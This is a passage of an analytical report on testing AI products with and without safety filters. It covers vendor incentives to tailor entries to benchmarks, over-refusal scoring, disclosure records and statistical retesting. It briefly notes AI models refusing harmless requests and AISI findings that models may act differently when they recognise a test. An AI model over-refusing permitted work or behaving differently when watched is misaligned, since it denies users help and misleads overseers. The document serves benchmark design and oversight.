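Operators can deal with some of this by dating each result and repeating the test, which costs money but requires no cooperation from the vendor. Raw endpoints are steadier because the weights change only when the vendor releases a new model or snapshot. They are therefore better for tracking progress over several years, although a customer may care more about the current filter than about a stable record.

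Open-weight models are a harder case because they have no single guarded version. Each host chooses its own filter or uses none, so an operator that required a guarded endpoint would have to choose a filter for these models. Using the same filter for all of them would make their results comparable, but perhaps nobody would run that combination of model and filter. A host would also learn little about other filters, since a catch rate depends on the model and the filter together.

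The operator could instead test each product in its default form, which for open weights means no external filter. This is fair to people who download the model and run it as it comes, but unfair to its developer when the model is compared with a closed rival that was tested with a filter. If the operator publishes this comparison, it should present the results as a ranking of default products, not of models.

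### Testing before and after mitigation

The case for requiring both results is that neither can be interpreted alone. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025), a paper from FAR.AI, argues that companies should test their models before and after adding safety measures. The first test shows the worst case if the safeguards fail, and the second shows whether they work. A guarded score alone can't show whether a product gives few dangerous answers because its safeguards are good or because the model lacks the knowledge to give them. In the second case, the safeguards could fail to contain a more capable successor.

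Bowen and colleagues wrote that most companies at the time published results from either before or after mitigation, but not both. OpenAI had reported both for its o1 model. Anthropic had reported capabilities using a version that rarely refused, and Google had reported only results after mitigation.

To illustrate the argument, the researchers ran two tests on four models. They measured knowledge with WMDP-Chem, a set of weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and measured how often each model complied. They called a model capable if it scored above 60% on the first test and unsafe in its behaviour if it complied with more than 20% of the requests.

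| Model | WMDP-Chem accuracy | Compliance with dangerous requests | Result under the two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% | Capable, but usually refuses |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | Capable and often complies |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% | Less capable and usually refuses |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% | Less capable and usually refuses |

Both tests are needed because the knowledge test doesn't distinguish o1 from GPT-4o, and the compliance test doesn't distinguish o1 from Gemini. Bowen and colleagues conclude that o1 appeared safe to offer through a controlled API as long as OpenAI kept the weights secure, while Claude and Gemini might be safe even with broader access. They regard GPT-4o as a serious concern. All four models are now old, so the study is of interest for its method.

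Bowen and colleagues say that the thresholds are arbitrary, but any accuracy threshold between 55% and 70%, combined with any compliance threshold between 15% and 50%, gives the same grouping. Outside those ranges, the grouping changes. With an accuracy threshold of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would join o1, and with one of 80%, none of the models would count as capable. The study doesn't establish which scores correspond to real danger, and a model that can answer chemistry questions may not be able to guide someone through making a weapon.

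A bigger weakness is that the researchers had no access to models without mitigations. They used the released models for both tests and treated the knowledge scores as a proxy for capability before mitigation. If a vendor had removed dangerous material from the training data, or if refusal training had lowered the model's score, the proxy would understate that capability. The case study therefore shows how to combine two measurements but doesn't include the "before" measurement that the argument requires.

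The terms also differ from those of a benchmark that requires raw and guarded results, because Bowen and colleagues count refusal training as a mitigation. Their "before" version is therefore a helpful-only model. Comparing it with the guarded product measures the combined effect of refusal training and filters, whereas comparing the raw and guarded endpoints measures only the effect of the filters. The choice of baseline made little difference on the contest prompts discussed earlier, because the helpful-only and raw models gave harmful answers almost equally often. The gap between those two models would probably be large on plain requests, which refusal training handles much better.

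Requiring both results roughly doubles the cost of testing and involves all the difficulties of raw access. As a lighter minimum, Bowen and colleagues suggest that companies disclose whether a model exceeds dangerous capability thresholds set in advance. They also want government institutes to test unmitigated models under strict security. The reported dispute over Mythos 5.1 shows that such access isn't guaranteed, and the July incident shows that strict security is hard to achieve. Two results are still more informative than one, but these problems make it unrealistic for every benchmark operator to require both from every vendor.

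### Separate classes for different configurations

Benchmarks of computer speed have long had a similar problem, because vendors can tune a machine for a test in ways that few customers would. MLPerf, a set of speed tests for machine learning that MLCommons now runs, split its entries into two divisions. As MLPerf (2019) explains, participants in the Closed division had to use the same AI model and training method, so that differences in speed came from the hardware and software. In the Open division, they could use any model. MLPerf based this split on an older sorting benchmark that had one division for comparison and another for new ideas.

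The rules also classified each system as available in the cloud, available on a customer's premises, a preview, or for research only. A preview system had to become available by the next round. A safety benchmark could use almost the same scheme. Fable 5 would be generally available, Mythos 5 available by invitation, and a helpful-only model for research only. An entry with a new filter could count as a preview, which would require the vendor to offer that filter to customers by a set date.

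Separate divisions don't guarantee that anyone will use both. MLPerf's Open division received its first entry only in the second round of training results, and that entry used the same model as the Closed division. AILuminate separates bare models from AI systems, but a vendor can appear in one class without appearing in the other.

SPEC, a benchmark suite that a consortium of computing companies introduced in 1988, handles this better in its processor tests. Every published result must include a base score, for which the tester compiles all the programs in a given language with the same settings. The tester may add a peak score, with settings tuned to each program. Because both scores come from the same machine, readers can compare them to see how much the tuning contributed.

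A safety benchmark could likewise require one configuration and make a second optional. The required configuration should be available to operators without special permission. For a closed product, that is the default guarded endpoint. For an open-weight model, it is the published weights with no external filter. The closed vendor could add a raw result, and the open-weight developer could add a result with its recommended filter. Readers could use the required results to compare default products, and compare each developer's two results to isolate the safeguard's effect.

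The comparison with speed tests has limits. Peak settings are meant to make a computer faster, so readers know which of the two SPEC scores should be higher. A filter can move safety and capability scores in opposite directions, so neither endpoint is always the "peak" version. Anyone who owns the computer can also repeat both SPEC runs, but an outsider needs a closed vendor's permission to check its raw result. For dangerous subjects, some raw results may have to be withheld or published only as a range.

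### Which rule suits which user

A company choosing a closed product needs a recent guarded result, from the application if its staff will use that, or from the API if it is building its own software. The raw score matters less, because the buyer can't use that version. An organisation that gets a model like Mythos 5 by invitation is an exception, because its version has fewer filters than the public one. The raw result is closer to what the organisation will run, and the organisation has to supply more of the protection itself.

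A company that hosts open weights should start with the raw result for those exact weights. If it plans to add a filter, it also needs a test of the model with that filter, which it will often have to run itself. A closed model's guarded score is useful for deciding whether to host a model at all, provided the company compares that score with one for the whole system it would build, including any filter.

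A regulator has the strongest case for requiring both endpoints. Before a release, it needs to know what the model could do if the safeguards failed, and testing a helpful-only version is the best way to find out. It also needs a guarded test to judge whether the safeguards are strong enough for the planned release. If the vendor plans to publish the weights, the guarded result loses most of its value, because anyone could run the model without the filter. If the regulator is investigating a complaint that a chatbot gave customers harmful advice, it should test the guarded version those customers used.

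Researchers need different endpoints depending on what they study. To study refusal training, they need raw endpoints with the same system prompt or none. To study a filter, they need to run the same prompts on the same model with and without it. Comparing two unrelated products in different classes is not enough. To study how agents behave, they also need to check whether the model identifies a task as a possible test, because AISI's results suggest that this may change how it acts, whichever endpoint they use.

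## What each rule rewards

An endpoint rule also affects how vendors behave. A good score attracts customers and a filter costs money, so a vendor that knows which version the operator will test can work out whether a filter is worth paying for.

### A vendor's payoff under four rules

Take vendor A from the earlier example, whose model has a violation rate of 12% without its filter and 3% with it, and suppose A has not built the filter yet. These amounts are invented:

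| Effect of the filter | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Cost of building it | −1 |
| Computing cost | −1 |
| Customers lost to slower answers | −1 |
| Customers lost to over-refusal | −2 |
| Fewer lawsuits and scandals | +2 |
| Extra sales from a published rate of 3% instead of 12% | +5 |

A can go without the filter, use it only for the test, or use it for both the test and its customers. If A uses it only for the test, it pays the building cost and gets the extra sales, and the other four amounts don't apply. If the operator publishes both scores, some buyers will rely on the raw score, so suppose the filter then brings in 4 instead of 5.

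| Rule | No filter | Filter in the test only | Filter in the test and the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw only | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| Guarded only | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Vendor's choice | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| Both required | 0 | +3 | +1 |

Under the raw-only rule, A loses 3 by giving customers a filter that stops three quarters of harmful answers, because the published score doesn't count the filter's effect. The rule rewards refusal training, so A has a reason to move money from filters to training. That could weaken protection against determined attackers, since the filters provided most of the protection in Anthropic's public contest.

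Under the other three rules, A earns most by testing with the filter and selling without it. Giving customers the filter always leaves A 2 worse off, because it costs 4 to run and saves only 2 in lawsuits and scandals. The endpoint rule can give A a reason to build the filter but not to ship it, since A's score doesn't depend on whether customers get it.

If lawsuits and scandals would cost A 6 instead of 2, shipping the filter is A's best choice under every rule, including the raw-only rule. A penalty can also deter the switch. If A would lose 10 when someone discovers it, a chance of discovery above 20% makes the expected loss greater than the 2 A saves by switching.

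On a capability test, a guarded-only rule gives A a reason to loosen its filter, because blocked questions can lower its score, as they lowered Fable 5's. Under a raw-only rule, having a filter doesn't lower A's score. If A may choose, it can enter the filtered product in safety tests and the raw model in capability tests, then advertise both results under one name.

### Default settings

Even without deception, the tested version can differ from the one customers use. If a filter is optional, the vendor can submit the model with the filter on, while many customers never enable it. Default settings therefore matter a great deal, and they vary among the large cloud services.

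Google's *Safety settings* gives "Off" as the default for the Gemini API's adjustable filters from Gemini 2.5 onwards. These filters cover harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and attempts to get past the filters. Google says this is because the model is safe enough without them. Google's earlier documentation gave a stricter default, "Block some", for older models.

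Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists other protections that customers can't disable on any Gemini model, including those against child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. The default Gemini API is therefore close to raw for hate speech but probably guarded for weapons.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, the filters for OpenAI's models are on by default. They block prompts and answers that Microsoft's classifiers rate as medium severity or worse for hate, violence, sexual content or self-harm. According to a 2024 version of Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, any customer could loosen the filters to block only high-severity content. A customer needs Microsoft's approval to switch them off.

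Amazon's Bedrock service lets customers decide whether to use its guardrails. Chakraborty's *Implementing a serverless architecture to detect absence of Guardrails* describes them as "optional by default" in requests to a model. The article shows companies how to build an alarm for requests that their staff send without guardrails, so forgetting them is evidently a practical problem.

| Service | Adjustable filters by default | Who can run without them |
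|---|---|---|
| Gemini API | Off, from Gemini 2.5 onwards | Anyone |
| Azure (OpenAI models) | On, at medium severity | Approved customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Absent unless the request includes them | Anyone |

An operator that tests an OpenAI model through Azure therefore also measures Microsoft's filters, and might get a different score through OpenAI's own API. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, Google doesn't update the adjustable filters for a model version it has already released. However, one passage on the same page still lists the older, stricter default, so it is safer for operators to set each filter explicitly than to rely on the documentation.

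### Whether published scores used the defaults

Researchers testing Gemini models have handled the filters differently. *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs LLaMA on Multilingual Sentiment Analysis* (2024) kept the default filters and left blocked answers out of the scores. *Bridging vision language model (VLM) evaluation gaps* (2025) loosened the text filters, but changing the image filters required a higher-tier account, and 2% of its tasks went unanswered even though the pictures were harmless. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark, counted every block as a correct refusal, which gave Google full credit for its filter.

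*ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a safety test in Korean and English contexts, tested the global models through commercial APIs, which may have filters, and ran the Korean models locally, where a vendor's API filters don't apply.

AILuminate's rules, as set out by Ghosh and colleagues, require the test settings to match either the vendor's defaults or settings that the vendor clearly recommends for the purpose. The second option lets a vendor recommend a filter that is off by default and earn a grade with it, while customers who never read the recommendation run the model without it. In the first English results, MLCommons listed Gemini 1.5 Pro as "API, with option" and didn't name the option, so a customer couldn't tell from the entry which setting to copy.

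Filters hardly affect the results of some benchmarks. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests whether AI agents in a company notice that a task is suspicious, and pairs each suspicious task with a harmless twin. Vendors' filters ended only 10 of its 13,500 runs, all on suspicious tasks, without changing any model's safety rank. A vendor would gain almost nothing from a special filter on such a test, so the temptation to use one is limited to benchmarks whose prompts trigger the filters.

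### The special version of Llama 4 Maverick

The best-documented case of a vendor submitting a special version took place on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena, and did not concern safety filters. Users of the site type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. In April 2025, Meta released its open-weight model Llama 4 Maverick. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" took second place on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*.

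Users who tried the released model noticed that it wrote differently. The Decoder (2025) reported that LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons, in which the experimental version gave long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. In a statement preserved by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. LMArena promised to change its policies and added the released version to the leaderboard. That version ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

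In Meta's defence, the name of the model it submitted included the word "experimental", and LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out. Meta said it experiments with many versions.

The Maverick case is good evidence that a vendor will tailor an entry to a test when the rules allow it. But Meta tailored the model's style to win votes, so the case is only indirect evidence about whether a vendor would switch on a safety filter for a test. It does show how such a switch could be discovered, since anyone could download the released Maverick and compare its answers with the published ones. Checking a filter is harder for a buyer if the benchmark's prompts are secret, as AILuminate's official ones are.

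### Testing many versions in private

Meta had entered other versions besides Maverick. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data from about 2 million Chatbot Arena comparisons and 243 models. It reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and that Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. Vendors could publish the best score and keep the others private.

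Picking the best of several scores biases the result upward even if the models are equally good, because each score includes some luck. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objects that the identical copies' margins of error, roughly 21 points either way, overlap. But picking the best score inflates the result because of this noise. If those margins are 95% intervals, the best of 27 identical entries would on average score about 20 points too high through luck alone.

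LMArena estimates a much smaller gain, about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The estimates are compatible, because more votes reduce noise. LMArena is also right to criticise the paper's simulated gains, which depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. Singh and colleagues give a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which can't both come from the same assumptions.

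The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena replies that its policy has been public since March 2024 and that any vendor may test many variants. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product. The researchers want every submitted score published and a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. LMArena offered a smaller change. If a vendor tests more than 10 variants at once, LMArena will mark the winner's score as provisional until it has 2,000 new votes.

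New votes correct for luck only if they arrive after the vendor has chosen its best-scoring version. A safety benchmark that runs once has no later results to correct the score. AILuminate limits the problem by not offering its official test on demand, but MLCommons also has an online practice test that uses about half of the full prompt set and closely predicts the official result. A vendor could use it to try several filter thresholds in private and submit the one that scores best. MLCommons forbids vendors from publishing practice results, so readers wouldn't learn how many thresholds the vendor had tried.

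### Rewarding a system that refuses everything

A test that counts only harmful answers has the opposite weakness. A stricter filter can only improve the score, and a system that refuses every request gets a perfect one. MLCommons acknowledges that AILuminate has this limitation but expects systems that refuse everything to be outliers. A more likely problem is that a vendor analyses the benchmark's hazard categories and tunes its system to refuse questions about them, which Ghosh and colleagues say the rules forbid.

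In *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test of models that handle both text and images, GPT-5 gave a higher share of harmless results than Gemini 2.5 on every task, but most of those results were refusals. Refusal is the right response to some of the prompts, but a score that counts only harm doesn't distinguish a system that refuses dangerous requests from one that refuses nearly everything on the same subject.

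FORTRESS, a benchmark from the data company Scale AI, deals with this by pairing prompts. Experts wrote harmful requests about weapons, terrorism and crime, and matched each with a harmless one on a similar topic. One prompt might ask for a plan to repeat a crime, and its match for a history of that crime. *Fortress* calculates a risk score by having three AI models judge each answer to a harmful prompt against four to seven yes-or-no questions written for that prompt. The score is the average share of questions that get a "yes" from most of the judges. The over-refusal score is the share of harmless prompts that the system declines.

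| System | Risk score | Over-refusal score | 100 minus both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1 | 66 |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4 | 77 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Invented system that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 0 |

These models are old, but their results show why a second score is useful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the lowest risk score of the three real systems, but it declines about one in five harmless requests. Scale AI ranks systems by risk alone, so the invented system would still come first. The over-refusal score is printed in brackets and helps only readers who check it.

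The last column applies a formula from *CyberDualEval* (2026), a cybersecurity benchmark. It adds the share of safe requests that a system answers to the share of risky requests that it refuses, then subtracts 1. A system that refuses everything scores zero, as does one that answers everything. The result is only approximate for FORTRESS, because its risk score measures how harmful the answers are as well as how often the system gives them. The formula also treats wrongly refusing one student as equal to giving one harmful answer, which is hard to defend when the harmful answer concerns a chemical weapon. Publishing the two scores separately lets readers choose the weights.

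The harmless prompts must also closely resemble the harmful ones, or a crude filter will pass. *RefusalBench* (2026) has 47 sets of three protein design prompts that differ only in the biological target, which ranges from benign to borderline to potentially dangerous. A filter that reacts to technical vocabulary would flag all three. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) counts the model's own refusals separately from the provider's blocks, so a vendor with a high over-refusal rate can see which of the two to fix.

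When a benchmark uses paired prompts, the over-refusal that drives away vendor A's customers also appears in its published results. A therefore gains less from making its filter as strict as possible for the test.

### Vendors that stay out

A vendor that expects a bad result can also decline to take part. On one of its results pages, MLCommons lists three systems that met its criteria but have no grade: a preview of xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and NVIDIA's Nemotron Super version of Llama 3.3. It says the vendors either prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit their results, but doesn't specify which vendor did which. The same three systems appear on its page for the Chinese trial.

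These systems did not necessarily do badly, since the vendors may have had legal or commercial reasons for having them removed. Distrust of the test is not an obvious explanation in NVIDIA's case, because the benchmark's technical paper lists an NVIDIA employee as its first author. But if vendors can see their results before asking for removal, the published grades will make the systems as a whole look better than they are, just as they do when a vendor publishes only its best variant.

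A demanding endpoint rule makes staying out of the benchmark more attractive. Suppose A would lose sales worth 4 by publishing its raw rate of 12%, because its rival's raw rate is only 6%. Under the rule that requires both results, A's payoff from shipping the filter falls from +1 to −3, and even the test-only filter yields −1. A does better to stay out and build no filter, for a payoff of 0. Listing absent systems by name, as MLCommons does, makes withdrawal at least slightly less attractive.

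### How strong the incentive to cheat is

MLCommons believes there is "little to no long-term incentive to 'cheat' the benchmark". This is plausible for a vendor that would lose more from a scandal than it saves by leaving out a filter. The official prompts are secret, and Ghosh and colleagues list periodic retesting among the safeguards MLCommons has adopted.

The claim is weaker in the short term. Vendors now replace their leading models every few months, so a vendor may make most of its sales from a misleading grade before a retest. The grades are also broad, and a small improvement can raise a system just below a boundary by a whole grade. MLCommons evidently sees some risk, because its list of ways the benchmark could fail includes vendors testing under conditions that customers don't get and changing a system without changing its name.

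Ghosh and colleagues say that MLCommons can restrict a vendor's use of its trademarks, correct the record publicly and ban a system permanently, even for an accidental violation. But the ban applies to the system under test, and MLCommons counts any change that affects the workflow as creating a new system. Unless MLCommons extends the ban to the vendor's later systems, the vendor may lose little more than a product it was about to replace.

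None of these cases shows a vendor removing safeguards from a product because of a benchmark. The idea that vendors do this, or would under a particular rule, is still an inference from their incentives. Google did turn its adjustable filters off by default, citing the safety of its models, and Anthropic has loosened Fable's filters several times, citing false alarms.

Google has documented one decision that went against the incentive to chase safety scores. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company's 2.0 models refused too many harmless requests and that it trained the 2.5 models to refuse fewer, although this could affect their automated safety scores. Google's reviewers checked the answers that counted against the new models and judged them to be false alarms or not egregious. That is Google's own assessment, but the decision suggests that user complaints can matter more to a vendor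 than a few points on a safety test.

The clearest sign of cheating would be a filter that blocks a benchmark's prompts during the official test but lets similar prompts through a month later. When the prompts are secret, the benchmark's operator is best placed to check for this.

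## What a published result should disclose

A benchmark operator can check whether a product has changed since testing only if it recorded exactly which system it tested. Readers need the same record because a label such as "API" omits most of what can affect a score.

### What the record should contain

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Model version and test date | Vendors change weights and filters without changing the product's name |
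| Access route and host | The application and the API can have different safeguards, and two hosts can run the same weights differently |
| System prompt, or "none" | Anthropic's consumer prompt cut Opus 5's violation rate by 60% |
| Temperature, attempts and reasoning effort | More attempts or more reasoning usually raise a capability score |
| Each external safeguard and its threshold | A stricter threshold stops more harmful requests and more harmless ones |
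| Fallback model | It earned part of the score |
| Share of items blocked or rerouted | It shows how much of the test the named model did itself |
| How the operator scored those items | This choice alone moved Fable 5 from 2nd to 94th place on one test |
| Special permissions | A vetted account may have fewer filters than an ordinary one |
| Whether customers can buy the same version | A vendor can submit a version it doesn't release, as Meta did with Llama 4 Maverick |

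*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) reports that the access route and web search both affect a model's output. An organisation that relies on tests of a single route therefore can't know whether the version its users get applies safeguards as consistently as the one tested. *IBIB* (2026), a protocol for testing companies' AI systems, identifies each system by its serving route instead of its model name.

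A benchmark may need more than one record. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, found that tasks within the same benchmark can use different prompts, settings and scoring rules. It proposes an "evaluation pipeline card" for each scored task. The model's serving details and the date would go in a separate record of the run, so an operator could write the card once and reuse it for every product. The proposal complements *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which would replace the usual line of model, benchmark and score with a structured record.

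### What official norms require

Of the four main official texts, only California's SB 53 is itself binding, and it requires developers to disclose almost nothing about how a test was set up. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties under it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). The text (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, with details such as its release date, intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".

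That list does not distinguish a guarded version from a raw one, so a vendor could summarise a weapons test without mentioning whether the filters were on. But the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. A vendor that presented a filtered result as proof that its model lacked a dangerous skill might therefore be taking a legal risk.

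Loosening a model's filter may not require a new report. The law requires one for a new or "substantially modified" model, and it defines a frontier model by its training. Each large developer explains in its own safety framework how it decides which modifications are substantial.

The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that vendors can follow the code or show in another way that they comply with the Act. The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the date the European Commission starts enforcement.

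The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to providers of the most advanced models "and not AI systems", but signatories recognise that risk assessments should consider the surrounding software because it can affect how well safeguards work. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories must give independent evaluators adequate access, for example to the "model version(s) with the fewest safety mitigations". This implies that a less protected version can need its own test, but the provision concerns evaluators' access and doesn't specify how benchmark operators should label public scores.

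The closest match to the list above is *Best Practice*, voluntary guidance from July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The network's ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises outside testers to "document whether model safeguards are enabled or disabled", to justify the choice, and to record the model version, provider, prompt templates, sampling settings and reasoning effort.

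Describing filters only as "enabled" or "disabled" is too coarse for some products, such as the version of Fable 5 for biology researchers, which had only some of its filters turned off. The guidance also mainly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal tests and attacks on safeguards, where filters usually matter most.

The network also recommends that testers compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate large gaps, because a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for instance by compressing the weights to save money. This check could mislead testers who don't know the configuration. A tester who compared Fable 5's score on ExploitBench with Anthropic's much higher figure for the unfiltered weights might look for a fault in the service when the filter caused the gap.

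The network built its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a voluntary draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the draft from January to March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also has a practice on qualifying claims. Neither practice mentions safeguards, as Princeton presents them, but item-level results would help a reader if the operator marked which items the safeguards blocked.

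A separate NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), defines a model as including "only the model architecture and parameters", which leaves out filters. Under that definition, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 would count as one model because they have the same weights. The draft explains that methods for documenting whole systems are less mature, and that NIST found no principled way to include some surrounding components and exclude others. This limit is reasonable for a document about models, but anyone using the template for a benchmark would have to add fields for safeguards.

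### A comparison rule that software enforces

Mozilla's any-guardrail, a software library for guard models, has a stricter rule than any of these texts. *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that every score in the library's registry carries a "comparison cohort", a record of the dataset and its revision, how the dataset's labels map to "harmful" and "harmless", the metric, the threshold policy and the software that ran the test. Two scores are comparable only if all of these match, and the program that prints the tables never puts scores from different cohorts side by side.

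A published result should disclose how the threshold was chosen. One tester might calculate a guard's F1 score at a fixed threshold of 0.5, while another tries many thresholds and reports the best result. If 0.5 is among the thresholds tried, the second method can't give a lower score on the same data. A table that mixed the two would favour guards whose testers chose the threshold after seeing the scores. The registry shows a missing score as a dash, never as zero, and records the origin of each number.

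The rule is only as reliable as the labels people enter. In Mozilla's example, the software field for a published score is "published:model-card", a label that two vendors' scores could share even if the vendors ran different code. The example also flags that the guard's developer had trained it on the test dataset, but the flag is not part of the cohort. That score could therefore still count as comparable with one from a guard that was not trained on that data, and readers would have to notice the flag themselves.

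The registry compares guard models, not complete products, and has no field for the model behind the guard. It can help a company choose a guard model to try, but the company still has to test it with its own model.

### A record for one product tested both ways

A registry of complete products would need both test fields and system fields. The test fields, such as the prompts and the grader, would have to match across compared results, as in Mozilla's registry. The system fields could differ, and the differences would determine what a comparison can show.

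Vendor A from the earlier example could have this record, with invented details:

| Field | Guarded entry | Raw entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Test** | | |
| Prompts | 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless, version 2 | Same |
| Grader | AI judge, version 4 | Same |
| Scoring of blocks | Not a violation, but over-refusal if the prompt was harmless | Same |
| **System** | | |
| Model | A-Chat, third snapshot | Same |
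| Test date | November 10, 2026 | Same |
| Access route | Public API, default settings | Public API, special account |
| System prompt | None | None |
| Sampling and reasoning | Temperature 1, one attempt, medium effort | Same |
| External safeguard | Output filter 5.1, default threshold | Off |
| Fallback | None | None |
| Special permission | None | Vendor switched the filter off |
| Can customers buy it? | Yes | No |
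| **Results** | | |
| Harmful prompts blocked | 150 of 1,000 | 0 |
| Violation rate | 3% | 12% |
| Over-refusal | 4% | 1% |

Suppose vendor B has two similar entries with the same test fields, system prompt and sampling settings. Its violation rate is 6% by default and 4.8% with its optional filter.

| Comparison | Violation rates | What a reader may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A guarded and A raw | 3%, 12% | The filter removes about three quarters of A's violations on these prompts |
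| A raw and B raw | 12%, 6% | B's model gives fewer harmful answers when neither has a filter |
| A guarded and B guarded | 3%, 4.8% | A's product does better, for a buyer who would switch on B's filter |
| A guarded and B raw | 3%, 6% | A's product does better with default settings, whichever model is safer |

Only the first row isolates the effect of a filter, because the configurations it compares differ only in the filter and the permission needed to switch it off. The estimate is still approximate because the model writes new answers in each run at temperature 1. The operator could remove this noise by saving the raw answers and passing them through the filter.

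Readers can also use the record to easily reject some claims, such as an advertisement that pairs A's 3% violation rate with a capability score from the raw entry. A result from version 1 of the prompts would belong in a different table, as it would in Mozilla's registry.

### Checking the version on sale

A configuration record is an unverified claim by the vendor or operator until someone checks it. A signed results file would help a little, because readers could confirm who issued it and that nobody had altered it. It wouldn't show whether customers still receive the configuration that was tested. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that none of the evaluation services it examined, from Amazon, Google and OpenAI, cryptographically signed its results. It concludes that providing cryptographic proof of how a test was run still requires research.

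The simplest check is to buy the product like any other customer. The operator opens an account that the vendor can't link to the benchmark, uses the default settings and repeats the test after release. It should write new prompts of the same kind, because the vendor may have kept the originals in its logs. This works for public versions but not for products like Mythos 5, whose users the vendor selects. Some vendors also prohibit benchmarking, so the operator may need advance permission for unannounced purchases.

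Suppose the operator retests A's guarded product with 1,000 new harmful prompts. Chance will move the result even if nothing has changed, so the operator needs a rule for raising an alarm. For two samples of 1,000 and a true rate of 3%, the standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000) = 0.0076, or 0.76 percentage points

An alarm at 1.645 standard errors, about 1.25 points above the first result, will be false 5% of the time. The chance of detecting a real change depends on its size and on the number of prompts in each test:

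| True violation rate at the retest | Chance of an alarm, 1,000 prompts | Chance of an alarm, 12,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (no change) | 5% | 5% |
| 4% | 38% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 80% | Almost 100% |
| 12% (filter missing) | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A missing filter is therefore easy to detect, but detecting a slightly looser one takes a much larger test. The calculation assumes that the two sets of prompts are equally difficult, which the operator can arrange by randomly splitting one large pool.

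An operator that checked 40 unchanged products every month at this level would raise about two false alarms a month. Setting the alarm at three standard errors would reduce that to about one every year and a half, and the test would still almost always catch a missing filter. Even a correct alarm isn't proof of cheating, since vendors also loosen filters to reduce over-refusal. If the vendor has published a new filter version, the operator should update the result, but if the vendor reports no change, it should explain the difference.

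A vendor or host can replace the model behind a product, and the product's violation rate may stay the same. If the model's weights are open, a tester can check for a replacement by running the published weights and comparing their answers with the API's, using the same prompt and settings. For example, suppose the tester asks each to name a colour 500 times, and the published weights answer "blue" 60% of the time. The tester flags a possible replacement if the API's share differs by more than 6 percentage points. When the models are the same, this gives a false alarm about 5% of the time.

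If the API actually runs a model that answers "blue" 50% of the time, the test misses the switch about one time in ten. At 57%, it misses the switch more than eight times in ten. A compressed copy of the right model might differ by even less, so a serious check would combine many prompts.

For a closed model, the tester cannot run the weights and must use answers saved from the official test as the reference. Comparing later answers with these can show that something changed, but not whether the cause was a new model, a new filter or a hidden system prompt.

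### Whether disclosure helps attackers

Vendors can object that a detailed record would help people get around their safeguards. Amironesei and Dunietz acknowledge that documentation can help attackers and that evaluation results useful to customers can also be useful to malicious users. The concern is most serious for exact thresholds and lists of prompts that got through. Without that information, attackers have to probe the service, which takes time and may lead the vendor to close their account.

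The risk of helping attackers is much less serious when a result discloses only the names of the components. Anthropic has published the general design of its classifiers and names its fallback models, yet Fable 5 was among the most resistant products on FAR.AI's leaderboard. It might have been even harder to defeat if Anthropic had kept the design secret, but this level of disclosure evidently doesn't make a filter useless.

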